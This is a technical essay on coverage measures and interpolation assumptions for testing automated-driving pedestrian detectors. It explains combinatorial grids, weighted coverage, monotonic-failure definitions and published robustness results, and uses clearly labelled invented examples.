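SCI = w₁ × (tested₁ / bins₁) + … + w_k × (tested_k / bins_k)

The weights w add up to 1. Their software uses a language model to turn descriptions of hazardous situations into simulator code. They ran 1,024 scenarios with the CARLA simulator's built-in autopilot and counted which values occurred for five parameters: the car's speed (7 values), the speed of the pedestrian or cyclist (5), the angle of approach (8), the initial distance (9) and the time of appearance (6). Every value occurred at least once, so with equal weights the index was 1.0. They call this 100% coverage of the parameter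 space.

Nine tests could have earned the same score if each used a new value for the distance and the other four parameters also changed until all their values had occurred. The five parameters have 7 × 5 × 8 × 9 × 6 = 15,120 combinations, and 1,024 runs can include at most 6.8% of them. Chandra Shekar and Arab also report an index of 0.68 for scenarios written by hand and 0.82 for scenarios from fixed templates. Those scores mean that some values never occurred, but they don't measure how many combinations any of the methods reached.

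Unlike the index, a second figure in the study counts combinations. The runs included 87% of the combinations that Chandra Shekar and Arab had identified as critical, such as high speed with little time to a collision. This figure is more informative than the index if the list of critical combinations is right. The runs also varied the weather, but weather is not one of the five parameters, so the index could be 1.0 without any test in fog.

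For a stricter count, ASAM's notation lets the tester cross several quantities, so that the list contains every combination of their bins. Crossing two quantities with 10 bins each gives 100 items, and crossing six gives a million.

A full grid follows the same idea with single values instead of bins. The tester picks levels for each parameter and runs every combination, so the number of tests is the product of the numbers of levels:

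N = n₁ × n₂ × … × n_k

Suppose each of the six parameters has 11 levels, with fog in steps of 0.05 and occlusion in steps of 0.1. The grid then has 11⁶ = 1,771,561 concrete scenarios. Chandra Shekar and Arab needed 20 to 25 seconds to simulate 30 seconds of driving. At 20 seconds per test, running the whole grid on one computer would take 410 days. Open-loop tests on single images are much faster, and at ten images a second the same grid takes about two days. But every additional parameter with 11 levels multiplies the number of tests by 11, so a grid with ten parameters would take 82 years at the same rate. Halving the steps gives each parameter 21 levels and makes the six-parameter grid 48 times larger.

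Of these tests, 161,051 are useless because the occlusion is 1, which means the pedestrian is completely hidden and no camera-based detector could pass. ASAM's notation lets the tester exclude such values. A tester could also exclude values at which the detector does badly, and the grade would stay at 100%, so an assessor should check the exclusions before the grade.

A complete grid includes every combination of the chosen levels, but no values between those levels. Each fog level occurs in 161,051 tests, yet no test has a fog intensity of 0.22. Tests at 0.25 would expose a detector that always fails between 0.23 and 0.26, but the 1.77 million tests would all miss a failure that occurs only between 0.21 and 0.24.

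### Pairs, triples and larger combinations

Combinatorial testing shortens the list by looking at a few parameters at a time. A suite has full t-way coverage if, for every group of t parameters, every combination of their levels occurs in at least one test. For t = 2, called pairwise testing, each fog level must occur with each sun elevation, each sun elevation with each distance, and so on. With k parameters of v levels each, the list contains

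C(k, t) × vᵗ

combinations, where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t parameters out of k. Coverage is the share of these combinations that the suite contains.

The six parameters form 15 pairs, and each pair has 11 × 11 = 121 combinations of levels, which makes 1,815 combinations in all. Each test covers 15 of them, one for each pair. Since a test covers only one of the 121 combinations of fog and sun elevation, full pairwise coverage requires at least 121 tests.

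In this case 121 tests are also enough. Number the levels of each parameter from 0 to 10, and let a and b each run through those numbers independently, which gives 121 tests. In each test, set the six parameters to the levels

b, a, a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b, a + 4b

and subtract 11 from any result as often as necessary to bring it back to between 0 and 10. Because 11 is a prime number, the levels of any two parameters determine a and b. No combination can therefore occur twice, and 121 tests with 15 pairs each cover all 1,815. Similar constructions reach the minimum for larger t.

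| t | Combinations to cover | Fewest tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 11 |
| 2 | 1,815 | 121 |
| 3 | 26,620 | 1,331 |
| 4 | 219,615 | 14,641 |
| 5 | 966,306 | 161,051 |
| 6 | 1,771,561 | 1,771,561 |

The saving grows with the number of parameters. With twelve parameters at 11 levels each, 121 tests still cover every pair, while the full grid needs 3.1 trillion.

Every test in such a suite uses levels that the tester chose at the start. Raising t adds combinations of those levels but no new values, so even the full grid at t = 6 has no test at a fog intensity of 0.22, which lies between two levels. A pairwise suite also omits most triples. Its 121 tests cover 121 of the 1,331 combinations of fog, sun elevation and clothing brightness, or 9%. A detector that fails only on dark clothing under a low sun at a fog intensity of 0.25 will probably pass all 121 tests.

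In *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues at the car supplier Bosch applied the method to images for testing camera perception. Their model of a child crossing at a junction has ten dimensions, including time of day, road condition and haze or fog, with 9,216 valid combinations. An open-source tool covered all 321 pairs of values with 21 tests and all triples with 73. The team also drew tests at random, 100 times for each suite size. Suites of 21 random tests missed about 28 pairs on average, suites of 50 missed about three, and suites of 100 usually covered every pair. Random selection covers the common pairs quickly, but most of the tests are needed to cover the last few.

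The method also scales to large parameter spaces. A model of roads and lanes with 15 dimensions and 1.8 trillion combinations needed 420 tests for full pairwise coverage. Adding road friction as a dimension required 63 more tests to restore that coverage, because the existing tests all had normal friction.

Gladisch and colleagues also measured the coverage of two public collections of driving images. The collections lacked detailed descriptions of the conditions, so the researchers recorded whether each class of object, such as a bus or a tunnel, appeared in an image. One collection, Cityscapes, has 34 such classes, which give 2,244 combinations of presence and absence across pairs of classes. Thirteen suitable images would cover them all, but the 2,307 training images covered 89.8% and the 464 validation images 82.9%. The other collection, from Audi, covered 96.4% with 10,557 images. Part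 of the gap in Cityscapes is an artefact of labels that have the same value in every image, but the lack of tunnels in its validation set is a real gap.

Fog is either present or absent in the ten-dimension model. A pairwise suite combines fog with every value of every other dimension, but all its foggy images may show fog of the same intensity. To answer a question about fog intensities between 0 and 0.5, the tester would have to replace "present" with several levels, and would still not test the intensities between those levels.

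Pairwise testing relies on the expectation that one or two factors are enough to cause most failures. Gladisch and colleagues take this expectation from studies of conventional software, including spacecraft and medical software. It is less obviously true of a neural network, which might miss an object when four factors each reduce contrast slightly.

*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) uses tests with one or two perturbations to predict how well a network performs under three or four at once. Its robustness score is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly at given severity levels. If perturbations acted independently, the scores would multiply, so a network that scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 under three separate perturbations would score 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 under all three together. Because independence often cannot be assumed, *TestifAI* instead trains a random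 forest on the results of the smaller tests. On four image tasks and one language task, its predictions had an aggregate error below 7%, with 60 to 80% fewer runs of the network.

That supports testing small combinations to estimate average accuracy. A tester can't use it to predict which pedestrian the detector will miss, because accuracy can be predictable even when individual errors are not. The networks were also classifiers, which label a whole input and don't have to locate anything in it.

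Neuron coverage applies the idea of coverage to the network instead of the scenario. In its basic form, it is the fraction of neurons whose output exceeded a threshold in at least one test. A tester can compute it without choosing any parameters or levels. Arif and colleagues object that such measures don't correspond to meaningful changes in the input and don't account for combinations of such changes. Images with fog at 0.2 and 0.24 may activate the same neurons above the threshold, with slightly different strengths, but only one may lead to a detection. Even 100% neuron coverage would not show which fog intensities the tester had run.

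### Values drawn inside the bins

If one fixed value per bin is too few, the tester can keep the bins and vary the value. In *SOTIF-Compliant Scenario Generation Using Semi-Concrete Scenarios and Parameter Sampling*, Birkemeyer, Fuchs and colleagues use semi-concrete scenarios, which fix discrete parameters, such as the model of the car ahead, and leave continuous ones, such as speed, as ranges. An algorithm selects a set of these scenarios that satisfies a t-way criterion, and the continuous values are then drawn at random. The tester can draw them from each parameter's whole range. Alternatively, experts divide each range into three sub-ranges, the algorithm also covers combinations of sub-ranges, and the values are drawn from within those sub-ranges.

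The baseline was the usual practice, in which an expert chooses one value for each sub-range. The comparison used 50 faulty versions of an adaptive cruise control, a system that adjusts a car's speed to the car ahead, created by injecting random faults. Each suite was scored by the share of these versions that it detected. The random draws were repeated ten times.

| Criterion | Values drawn from | Tests (baseline) | Faults found, compared with the baseline |
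|---|---|---|---|
| Every single value | whole range | 5 (7) | more, large effect (p = 0.042) |
| Every single value | sub-ranges | 7 (7) | more, medium effect (p < 0.069) |
| Every pair | whole range | 30 (80) | no difference (p = 1.0) |
| Every pair | sub-ranges | 80 (80) | more, large effect (p < 0.005) |

The p-value in the second row is just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. In the third row, 30 tests with random values did as well as 80 with fixed ones. In another variant, the values were redrawn, up to 50 times, whenever no object came into the sensor's view during the first ten seconds. This clearly helped only the smallest suite.

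Birkemeyer and colleagues conclude that an expert's representative value does not produce equivalent behaviour in every scenario. For example, a speed that represents "fast" on a straight road doesn't represent the same thing in a sharp bend. In the fog sweep, random values have an advantage because a value drawn between 0.2 and 0.3 can be 0.24, which the fixed test at 0.2 never tries. Bin coverage doesn't reflect this improvement, since it is 100% in both cases.

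It is unclear how far the result applies to a pedestrian detector. The experiment was on cruise control, and the injected faults are more like the malfunctions covered by ISO 26262 than a trained network's weakness in fog.

### Conditions that resemble each other

A tester can also save effort by dropping whole types of conditions. *Development of an Effective Corruption-Related Scenario-Based Testing Approach for Robustness Verification* (Hsiang and Chen, 2024) proposes a filter that removes types of image corruption that resemble another type too closely. The overlap threshold sets how much similarity is allowed.

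The experiment used simulated city and motorway scenes and nine types of corruption: fog, rain, raindrops on the windscreen and six kinds of camera pixel defect. Hsiang and Chen's 2023 preprint of the same study reports that three types remained at a threshold of 0.4. Fog represented rain, one pixel defect represented the other five, and raindrops represented only themselves. Raising the threshold to 0.6 for the city, or 0.5 for the motorway, added a second pixel defect. The complete test set for each environment contained 28 groups of 5,400 images, or 151,200 images in total. Keeping only the three types and the undamaged images would leave 11 groups, or 59,400 images.

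To check whether the reduction lowers performance, they retrained a detector in two ways, once on all nine types at all severity levels and once on selected severities of the three remaining types. They tested both versions on all nine types. In the city, average precision was 75.8% with the full training set and 75.06% with the reduced one. On the motorway, it was 89.38% and 88.55%. Adding a fourth type to the reduced set brought no significant improvement. This is convincing evidence about average performance for this detector and these scenes, but it does not establish that rain and fog make the detector miss the same pedestrians.

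The overlap threshold selects types of corruption but doesn't determine which severities the tester runs. For the retraining, Hsiang and Chen looked for the severities at which precision fell fastest from one level to the next, which for fog was between 50 and 20 metres of visibility. Their fog levels ran from 200 metres, an intensity of 0.25 in the tool calibrated earlier, to 20 metres, where the intensity is five times the upper limit of 0.5. These levels would leave the lower half of the fog range in the running example untested.

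They also tried two corruptions together, such as fog with raindrops on the windscreen. Every version of the detector did significantly worse than with one corruption, including the one trained on such combinations. Dropping similar types of corruption may be a reasonable way to reduce the number of tests, but the remaining types still have to be tested in combination.

### How often conditions occur

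The criteria so far count a bin that the car encounters every day and one that it encounters once a year as equal. Frequency-weighted coverage gives each bin i the probability pᵢ that its conditions occur in operation and adds up the probabilities of the bins that the tests have filled:

weighted coverage = Σ pᵢ, over all filled bins

The table applies this to the invented weather record and the six tests at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Each bin excludes its upper limit, except the last, which includes 0.5.

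| Fog intensity | Share of all hours | Share of foggy hours | Filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.05 | 97.1% | – | yes |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 2.0% | 69.0% | no |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.7% | 24.1% | yes |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.2% | 6.9% | yes |

The same six tests fill 75% of the bins and represent 98% of all hours, but only 31% of the foggy hours. One test in clear weather would already represent 97.1% of all hours, so the 98% figure would be misleading in a safety case for driving in fog. The alternative plan, with tests at 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, fills all four bins and scores 100% on each measure. However, it fills the bin from 0.05 to 0.1 with a test at the very edge, so a failure at 0.07 would go unnoticed.

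Frequency-based coverage can also measure how much of the recorded traffic a set of scenarios describes. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* proposes several such measures, including the percentage of relevant road users in the recordings that are part of at least one scenario. The data came from more than 40,000 km of motorway driving, from which software extracted over 200,000 scenarios. The percentage fell when the definition of "relevant" included vehicles farther away. A low percentage can show that a scenario catalogue leaves out much of what happens on the road, which counting bins within the catalogue cannot show. The measure still depends on the definition of "relevant" and on the software that recognises the scenarios.

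Weighted coverage doesn't change when the tester adds a thousand tests to a bin that is already full. Representativeness does, because it compares the proportions of the whole suite with those of the road. ISO/PAS 8800 lists it among the safety properties of data. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, measure it in two ways. One is the total variation distance:

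D = ½ × Σ |πᵢ − θᵢ|

Here πᵢ is the share of the suite in category i, and θᵢ is the share of that category in operation. The distance is 0 if all the shares agree and 1 if the suite and the road have no category in common. The other measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, first averages the two distributions, mᵢ = ½(πᵢ + θᵢ), and then computes

½ × Σ πᵢ log(πᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ × Σ θᵢ log(θᵢ/mᵢ)

It is also 0 when the distributions agree.

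Nobody knows the true shares on the road, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues estimate them from observations and a prior assumption. They vary the assumption's weight from 5 to 20 imaginary observations, which gives an interval for the distance instead of a single value. A wide interval means the developer needs more data.

Their example divides driving into 32 categories, from five factors with two values each, and uses 1,600 synthetic scenarios in which difficult conditions are deliberately overrepresented. They calculate a distance of 0.0011 to 0.0045 between the suite and the road, and call the suite highly representative. The distance seems to be small because the counts from the suite also served as the observations of the road, so the suite was compared largely with itself. The distance grows almost in proportion to the weight of the prior assumption, which is what this reuse would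 produce. Undoing the effect gives a distance of about 0.37 between the suite and the prior assumption, which is far from negligible. The formulas remain usable, but a developer needs road data that did not come from the test suite.

A representative suite may be poor at finding failures. Of the earlier plans for 1,000 tests, the one that follows the weather record has a total variation distance of almost 0 from that record, but it has only two tests at fog values of 0.2 or above. The plan that spreads the tests evenly over the fog range has a distance of 0.87, close to the maximum of 1, but it has about 60 tests between 0.23 and 0.26.

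## Why one test is taken to speak for its neighbours

A suite can score 100% on any of these coverage measures and still leave almost every fog intensity untested. Mori (2024) notes in *Defining Object Detection Requirements for Safe Automated Driving* that scenario-based testing therefore needs an argument for interpolation, which extends results to the values between two tests, and another for extrapolation, which extends them to new scenarios.

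To see what an argument for interpolation has to assume, suppose somebody has mapped the pedestrian detector's failure set completely. (The numbers are invented, and they replace the failures assumed in earlier examples.) With the other five parameters fixed as before, the detector fails at fog intensities from 0.126 to 0.146, passes again, and then fails at every intensity above 0.60:

F = [0.126, 0.146] ∪ (0.60, 1]

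On the scale of the tool calibrated earlier, the failure interval corresponds to light fog, with visibility of about 340 to 400 metres. A dark panel 25 metres away keeps more than 80% of its contrast in such fog. At 0.60, visibility is about 83 metres.

A tester who doesn't know any of this runs two tests, at 0 and 0.5. Both pass, and the tester concludes that the detector passes everywhere in between. The conclusion is false, but it sounds reasonable because at least one of four premises usually stands behind it:

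1. Equivalence: values in the same class behave alike.
2. Smoothness: a small change in a parameter causes only a small change in the result.
3. Boundary: failures lie at or beyond the ends of the range, so a detector that passes at both ends passes inside.
4. Severity: a stronger perturbation never makes the task easier.

If the whole range is one equivalence class, either of the two tests is enough. The boundary premise requires both. Under the severity premise, the test at 0.5 is enough on its own. If we assume only smoothness, even both tests are not enough, because the detector's confidence could fall gradually below the threshold and rise again between them.

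Adding tests at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 doesn't expose the error, because the detector passes all of those as well.

### Equivalence classes and boundary values

Two of the premises come from software testing. Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software development, lists four ways to derive test cases for a software unit: analysing the requirements, forming equivalence classes, analysing boundary values, and guessing likely errors from experience. It recommends equivalence classes and boundary values at ASIL A and highly recommends them at ASIL B to D. To analyse boundary values, engineers test at the edges of the equivalence classes and just beyond them.

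Both methods suit conventional code. Suppose a function hands control back to the driver when the car's speed exceeds 60 km/h. The program contains a single comparison, so speeds fall into two classes, those up to 60 and those above it. A test at 30 km/h takes the same path through the program as a test at 31, so running both would be a waste. Programmers often make mistakes in the comparison, for example by writing "at least 60" where the requirement says "more than 60". Tests at 59, 60 and 61 expose that mistake, which a test at 30 would miss. The discrepancy in Shakeri's motorway example is of this kind.

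Even here the classes are partly a guess, because the code may contain an undocumented special case for, say, 47 km/h. But engineers can read the code, and under Part 6 they should also measure which statements and branches the tests have executed. The special case would show up as a branch that no test had executed.

This check is nearly useless for a neural network. The program performs the same sequence of multiplications and additions on almost every image, with or without fog, so a single image executes nearly all of the code. The closest thing to a branch is a unit of the network that outputs zero until its input exceeds a threshold. A change in fog from 0.12 to 0.13 may switch many of these units at once, and there are too many possible combinations of on and off units to list.

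The tester also cannot take the classes from a specification, because learned perception has training images in its place, and these do not mark where one kind of fog ends and the next begins. The tester can call 0.1 to 0.2 "light fog" and pick a representative value, but this class contains both passing and failing values. The right classes for the example are 0 to 0.126, 0.126 to 0.146, 0.146 to 0.60, and 0.60 to 1. A tester could draw them only after finding the failures that the classes were supposed to help find.

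Testing at boundary values has the same defect. The limit of 0.5 came from a weather record and corresponds to nothing in the network's weights, and tests at 0.49, 0.5 and 0.51 all pass.

It makes sense to test the upper end of a fog range because thick fog removes more of the signal than thin fog. This is the severity premise, and it is unrelated to comparisons in code, which are the reason Part 6 has for testing the ends of a range. A developer who cites Part 6 to justify testing a detector at the ends of its range is therefore using the method where its justification doesn't apply.

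### Small changes and small effects

In *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving*, Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020) examine the assumptions behind each step of scenario-based testing. They point out that any finite list of test values leaves gaps in which a safety violation may go undiscovered.

According to Neurohr and colleagues, testers often assume that slight changes in a scenario's parameters lead to slight changes in what they measure, such as a vehicle's trajectory or a score for how critical the situation is. This smoothness assumption makes the gaps between tested values seem harmless, because it lets testers extend the result of one scenario to its neighbours. It also lets them try a few nearby values to work out in which direction scenarios become harder.

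For a car's motion, it is often reasonable to assume that one test result also holds for nearby parameter values. A car braking at 6 metres per second squared needs 16.1 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 16.7 metres from 51 km/h, so there is no need to test 50.5 km/h separately.

Neurohr and colleagues object that smoothness "cannot easily be assumed", because automated vehicles depend on machine learning to process sensor readings, and minor changes in the input can make such algorithms misclassify. They want anyone who relies on smoothness to supply evidence for it.

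The source cited for these misclassifications is a survey of adversarial attacks, in which an attacker searches for the change to an image that will fool the network. Fog alters the whole image according to a fixed rule, without any such search, so a network that an attacker can easily fool might still respond smoothly to fog. The argument is therefore a good reason to demand evidence of smoothness, but not to conclude that fog sweeps miss failures.

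*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) states that neural networks for object detection can react in an extremely non-linear way to slight variations in weather, so it is generally unclear whether the results of two similar concrete scenarios also hold for the scenarios between them.

*The Inadequacy of Discrete Scenarios in Assessing Deep Neural Networks* (Mori, Liang and colleagues, 2022) formalised and evaluated the process of choosing discrete parameter values and, as its title indicates, judged discrete scenarios inadequate. In his thesis two years later, Mori wrote that earlier work he had co-authored, presumably this study, had shown that interpolation between scenarios "may not be applicable" to components based on deep neural networks. This cautious wording means that a tester can't use interpolation by default, but it doesn't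 indicate how often interpolation goes wrong or how close together the tests would have to be.

A pass/fail verdict never varies smoothly, because it jumps at the threshold. Confidence can vary smoothly, but even then a pass extends to neighbouring values only if the confidence is some margin above the threshold. Suppose the confidence is 0.62 at a fog intensity of 0.1 and the threshold is 0.5. A fall of less than 0.05 for each 0.01 of fog would bring the confidence down to the threshold at 0.126. On a plot, this would be a shallow dip that most engineers would call smooth. Unless the tester knows how fast the confidence can change, they cannot tell from smoothness how far from 0.1 the pass can be trusted.

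The position of the box can jump even when every confidence score changes gradually. Many detectors propose several overlapping boxes for one person and keep only the one with the highest confidence. Suppose one box surrounds the whole pedestrian, with confidence 0.61 and IoU 0.80, and another surrounds only the upper body, with confidence 0.60 and IoU 0.45. A little more fog lowers the first box's confidence to 0.59 and leaves the second's unchanged. The detector now keeps the upper-body box, so the IoU drops from 0.80 to 0.45 and the test fails.

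### What monotonic failure means exactly

Perturbations often make detectors worse, and *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) lists this reduced performance among the limitations that matter for driving. But that description fits a detector that fails, recovers and fails again as the perturbation grows, which the severity premise rules out, just as well as one that gets steadily worse.

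Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, turn the premise into a definition. Let x be an image taken in normal conditions and φ(x, i) the same image after a tool has added fog, or some other condition, at intensity i. M(x) is the detector's output, which they simplify to one object with a class and a box. They write M(x) ≈ M(x′) if the outputs for two images have the same class and their boxes overlap by more than a chosen tolerance δ, and M(x) ≁ M(x′) otherwise. The detector is monotonic in failures with respect to φ if two conditions hold for all images x and all i between 0 and 1:

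M(x) ≁ M(φ(x, i)) ⇒ M(x) ≁ M(φ(x, j)) for all j > i

M(x) ≈ M(φ(x, i)) ⇒ M(x) ≈ M(φ(x, j)) for all j < i

The first condition is that a detector that fails at one intensity also fails at every higher one. The second is that a detector that passes at one intensity also passes at every lower one. The two are equivalent except at the end points, because each rules out failing at one intensity and passing at a higher one.

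Two tests on one image can therefore refute the claim that a detector is monotonic, as a failure at 0.13 and a pass at 0.5 do in the running example. No finite number of tests can prove the claim, because the definition covers all images and all intensities. Pettersen and Zhu write that "it is unclear if object detection ML models are monotonic in failures."

The definition depends on the tool φ, so a detector may be monotonic with one fog tool and not with another. It also compares the detector's output in fog with its own output in clear air. If the detector calls a pedestrian a cyclist in clear air and gets the class right in fog, Pettersen and Zhu's comparison counts the correct answer as a failure. If it makes the same mistake at every intensity, it never fails. A safety requirement refers to the actual pedestrian, so for a safety case the tester has to replace M(x) ≈ M(φ(x, i)) with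 "the detector meets the pass criterion at intensity i". The two conditions keep the same logic, but a detector can now fail at intensity 0, which is impossible when its own output in clear air is the reference.

This can happen for reasons that have nothing to do with learning. Fog mixes an object's own brightness with the brightness of the fog, and the share of fog grows with distance:

L(d) = L₀ × e^(−σd) + A × (1 − e^(−σd))

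L₀ is the object's brightness, A is the fog's brightness, and σ is the extinction coefficient. For example, a pedestrian with a brightness of 0.1 might stand 25 metres away, in front of an equally dark hedge at 100 metres, in fog with a brightness of 1. In clear air, the pedestrian would blend into the hedge. Fog brightens the hedge more than the pedestrian because the hedge is farther away.

| Fog intensity | Pedestrian | Hedge | Difference |
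|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

A detector that relied on brightness alone would miss this pedestrian in clear air but find them in fog. The earlier rule that fog steadily lowers contrast applied to a dark panel against the horizon and doesn't hold for every background, so optics alone cannot guarantee the severity premise.

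The premise is attractive because it saves work. If the values of every parameter in the pedestrian crossing could be ranked by severity, one test at the hardest permitted combination would cover the whole six-dimensional space and replace the grid of 1.77 million tests.

### A search that skips the first failure

Pettersen and Zhu measure robustness by the first failure coefficient, the lowest intensity at which the detector fails on an image. For the running example it is 0.126. The straightforward way to look for it is to start at 0 and raise the intensity step by step until the detector fails, which is a linear search. They point out that a faster method such as binary search can be used instead if failures are monotonic.

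Binary search starts with a range, here the full range from 0 to 1, in which the detector passes at the lower end and fails at the upper end. It tests the midpoint, discards the lower half after a pass or the upper half after a failure, and repeats with the remaining half.

| Midpoint tested | Result | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | pass | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.75 | fail | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 0.625 | fail | 0.5 to 0.625 |
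| 0.563 | pass | 0.563 to 0.625 |
| 0.594 | pass | 0.594 to 0.625 |
| 0.609 | fail | 0.594 to 0.609 |
| 0.602 | fail | 0.594 to 0.602 |

After seven midpoints, the search has narrowed the answer to about 0.60, almost five times the true value. It loses the failure interval at the first midpoint, because the pass at 0.5 removes every lower intensity from the search. The search has found a real boundary between passing and failing, so more tests would only locate it more precisely. A careful developer might then limit the ODD to 0.5 and believe that this leaves a safety margin of 0.1.

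Changing the upper limit of the search doesn't help. Any limit from just above 0.60 to 1 puts the first midpoint between 0.30 and 0.50, where the detector passes. If the tester searches only the required range, from 0 to 0.5, the detector passes at both ends, so the search has no failing end to start from.

Linear search can find a low failure without the severity premise, but it still assumes that no failure lies between two steps that pass. With steps of 0.01, it stops at 0.13, close to the true value. With steps of 0.025, the size Pettersen and Zhu used in their experiment, it tests 0.125 and 0.150, which lie just outside either end of the failure interval, and continues to 0.625.

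Neurohr and colleagues describe a related problem for searches over many parameters at once. The set of scenarios whose criticality score reaches a threshold may have several separate parts, and an optimisation algorithm may miss some of them. The tester then cannot claim to have covered all critical cases. Neurohr and colleagues suggest that the tester may have to run the algorithm repeatedly, with different step lengths or starting points. In the running example, the failure set has two separate parts, and binary search finds the edge of only one.

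### Average curves

Published robustness results are often curves of average performance against intensity. *Efficient Computation of Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Arcaini, Bombarda and colleagues), for instance, describes measuring a network's accuracy over many datasets, each made by altering the input data. Such a curve can fall steadily even when the detector's failures are not monotonic, as the invented results below show for five pedestrians at four fog intensities.

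| Pedestrian | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| B | fail | pass | fail | pass |
| C | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| D | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| E | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Share of passes | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% |

The average falls by exactly 20 percentage points at each step, although the detector misses A at 0.2 and finds A again at 0.3, and loses and regains B twice. Monotonic failure must hold for every image, so either pedestrian is enough to refute it. The average can fall at every step despite any number of recoveries, as long as new failures outnumber them each time.

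If the same images are tested at two intensities and the share of passes is larger at the higher one, the detector must have recovered on at least one image, failing at the lower intensity and passing at the higher. A rise in average confidence does not show this, because the average can go from 0.2 to 0.3 without any detection crossing the threshold.

Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues similarly argue that robust accuracy, a common summary measure, fails to capture how robust a network is on individual inputs. Gladisch and colleagues say that, for verification, they are interested in each individual test and not in a statistical aggregate. A developer who wants to argue that failures are monotonic has to keep the results for every image at every intensity, because the recoveries cannot be reconstructed from the averages.

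### Results that change from run to run

The definition treats the detector's output at a given intensity as fixed, but two runs with the same settings may disagree. Some tools place fog patches or raindrops at random, simulators add random sensor noise, and parallel processors may add numbers in a different order, which slightly changes the rounding. If the detector's confidence is close to the threshold, these variations can move it from one side to the other.

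Under these conditions, a single sweep can show a recovery purely by chance. Suppose the runs are independent and the detector's probability of failing rises with fog intensity, from 5% at 0.1 through 10%, 20% and 40% to 70% at 0.5. The probability that a sweep of these five tests shows a failure followed by a pass at some higher intensity is about 34%. Taken literally, the definition would therefore count about a third of sweeps as refuting monotonic failure, even though more fog always makes this detector more likely to fail.

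The natural fix is to apply the definition to the probability of failure, p(i), and require that p(i) never falls as i increases. The tester then has to repeat the test several times at each intensity. If the system failed all 20 runs at intensity 0.13 and passed all 20 at 0.2, that would be strong evidence of a real recovery, while one failure and one pass would be very weak evidence.

The tester can also fix the seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices, to make every run repeatable. The original definition then applies again, but the claim covers only one pattern of fog patches. With another seed, the failure interval may move or disappear.

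### Parameters without an order of severity

Unlike fog density, sun azimuth (the compass direction of the sun) has no natural zero and no direction in which the condition steadily becomes more severe. Suppose a car drives due west, towards 270 degrees, and low sun blinds the camera at azimuths from 255 to 285 degrees. The detector fails in that interval and passes at 300. This failure looks non-monotonic, but it would not surprise an engineer. If the car turns north, the same glare occurs from 345 to 360 degrees and from 0 to 15. The single failure interval now appears as two, only because the compass scale starts at north. The boundary premise does not apply here either, because 0 and 360 degrees are the same direction and the range has no real ends.

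The tester can often choose a better parameter, such as the angle between the sun and the direction of the camera. This angle orders tests by direct glare, which is worst at 0 degrees and absent at large angles. The order applies only to glare. When a low sun is directly behind the car, there is no direct glare, but the car's own shadow may fall on the pedestrian.

Clothing brightness, one of the six parameters of the pedestrian crossing, runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. A pedestrian is hardest to see when the clothing matches the background, so these values do not order the tests by severity. Against a grey wall with a brightness of 0.4, a detector might fail from 0.35 to 0.45 and pass at both 0 and 1. A tester could order the tests by using the difference in brightness between clothing and wall instead, but would have to recalculate it for a wall of a different brightness.

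## Evidence that detectors fail at small perturbations and recover at larger ones

The failure interval in the running example, at fog intensities from 0.126 to 0.146, is invented. Experiments are needed to show whether real detectors have such intervals. Pettersen and Zhu left open whether failures are monotonic, but their experiment was almost sufficient to answer that question for four detectors.

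### Where four detectors first fail

Pettersen and Zhu started with 100 ordinary images, 60 from dashboard cameras and 40 from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. They altered the images with Automold, a library that can add fog, rain, snow, shadows or sun flare, and can brighten or darken the picture. For each effect, they generated versions of every image at strengths from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.025.

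They tested four detectors. Two are small, fast models from the YOLO family, the older YOLOv5s and the newer YOLOv11s. The third, Faster R-CNN, is slower because it first proposes regions of the image and then classifies them. The fourth is called Detectron2, which is the name of a software library that contains several detectors. For each image, they used the linear search described earlier, which stops at the first failure. The table gives the average perturbation strength at the first failure, with the standard deviation across images in brackets.

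| Effect | YOLOv5s | YOLOv11s | Faster R-CNN | Detectron2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.590 (0.261) | 0.611 (0.275) | 0.700 (0.184) | 0.542 (0.251) |
| Rain | 0.394 (0.259) | 0.402 (0.239) | 0.621 (0.204) | 0.404 (0.209) |
| Snow | 0.193 (0.233) | 0.151 (0.177) | 0.365 (0.178) | 0.125 (0.201) |
| Shadow | 0.202 (0.253) | 0.195 (0.211) | 0.512 (0.038) | 0.104 (0.160) |
| Sun flare | 0.504 (0.293) | 0.527 (0.255) | 0.844 (0.136) | 0.545 (0.367) |
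| Brighten | 0.240 (0.315) | 0.250 (0.287) | 1.000 (0.000) | 0.165 (0.278) |
| Darken | 0.886 (0.244) | 0.905 (0.242) | 0.988 (0.015) | 0.885 (0.275) |

Over all seven effects, Faster R-CNN averages 71.9%, YOLOv11s 43.5%, YOLOv5s 43.0% and Detectron2 39.6%. The newer YOLO is hardly more robust than the older one overall, and it is less robust in snow and shadow. Brightening never made Faster R-CNN fail, while Detectron2 failed at an average brightening strength of 0.165. The Detectron2 library includes versions of Faster R-CNN, so a gap this wide may be due more to settings or training than to network design.

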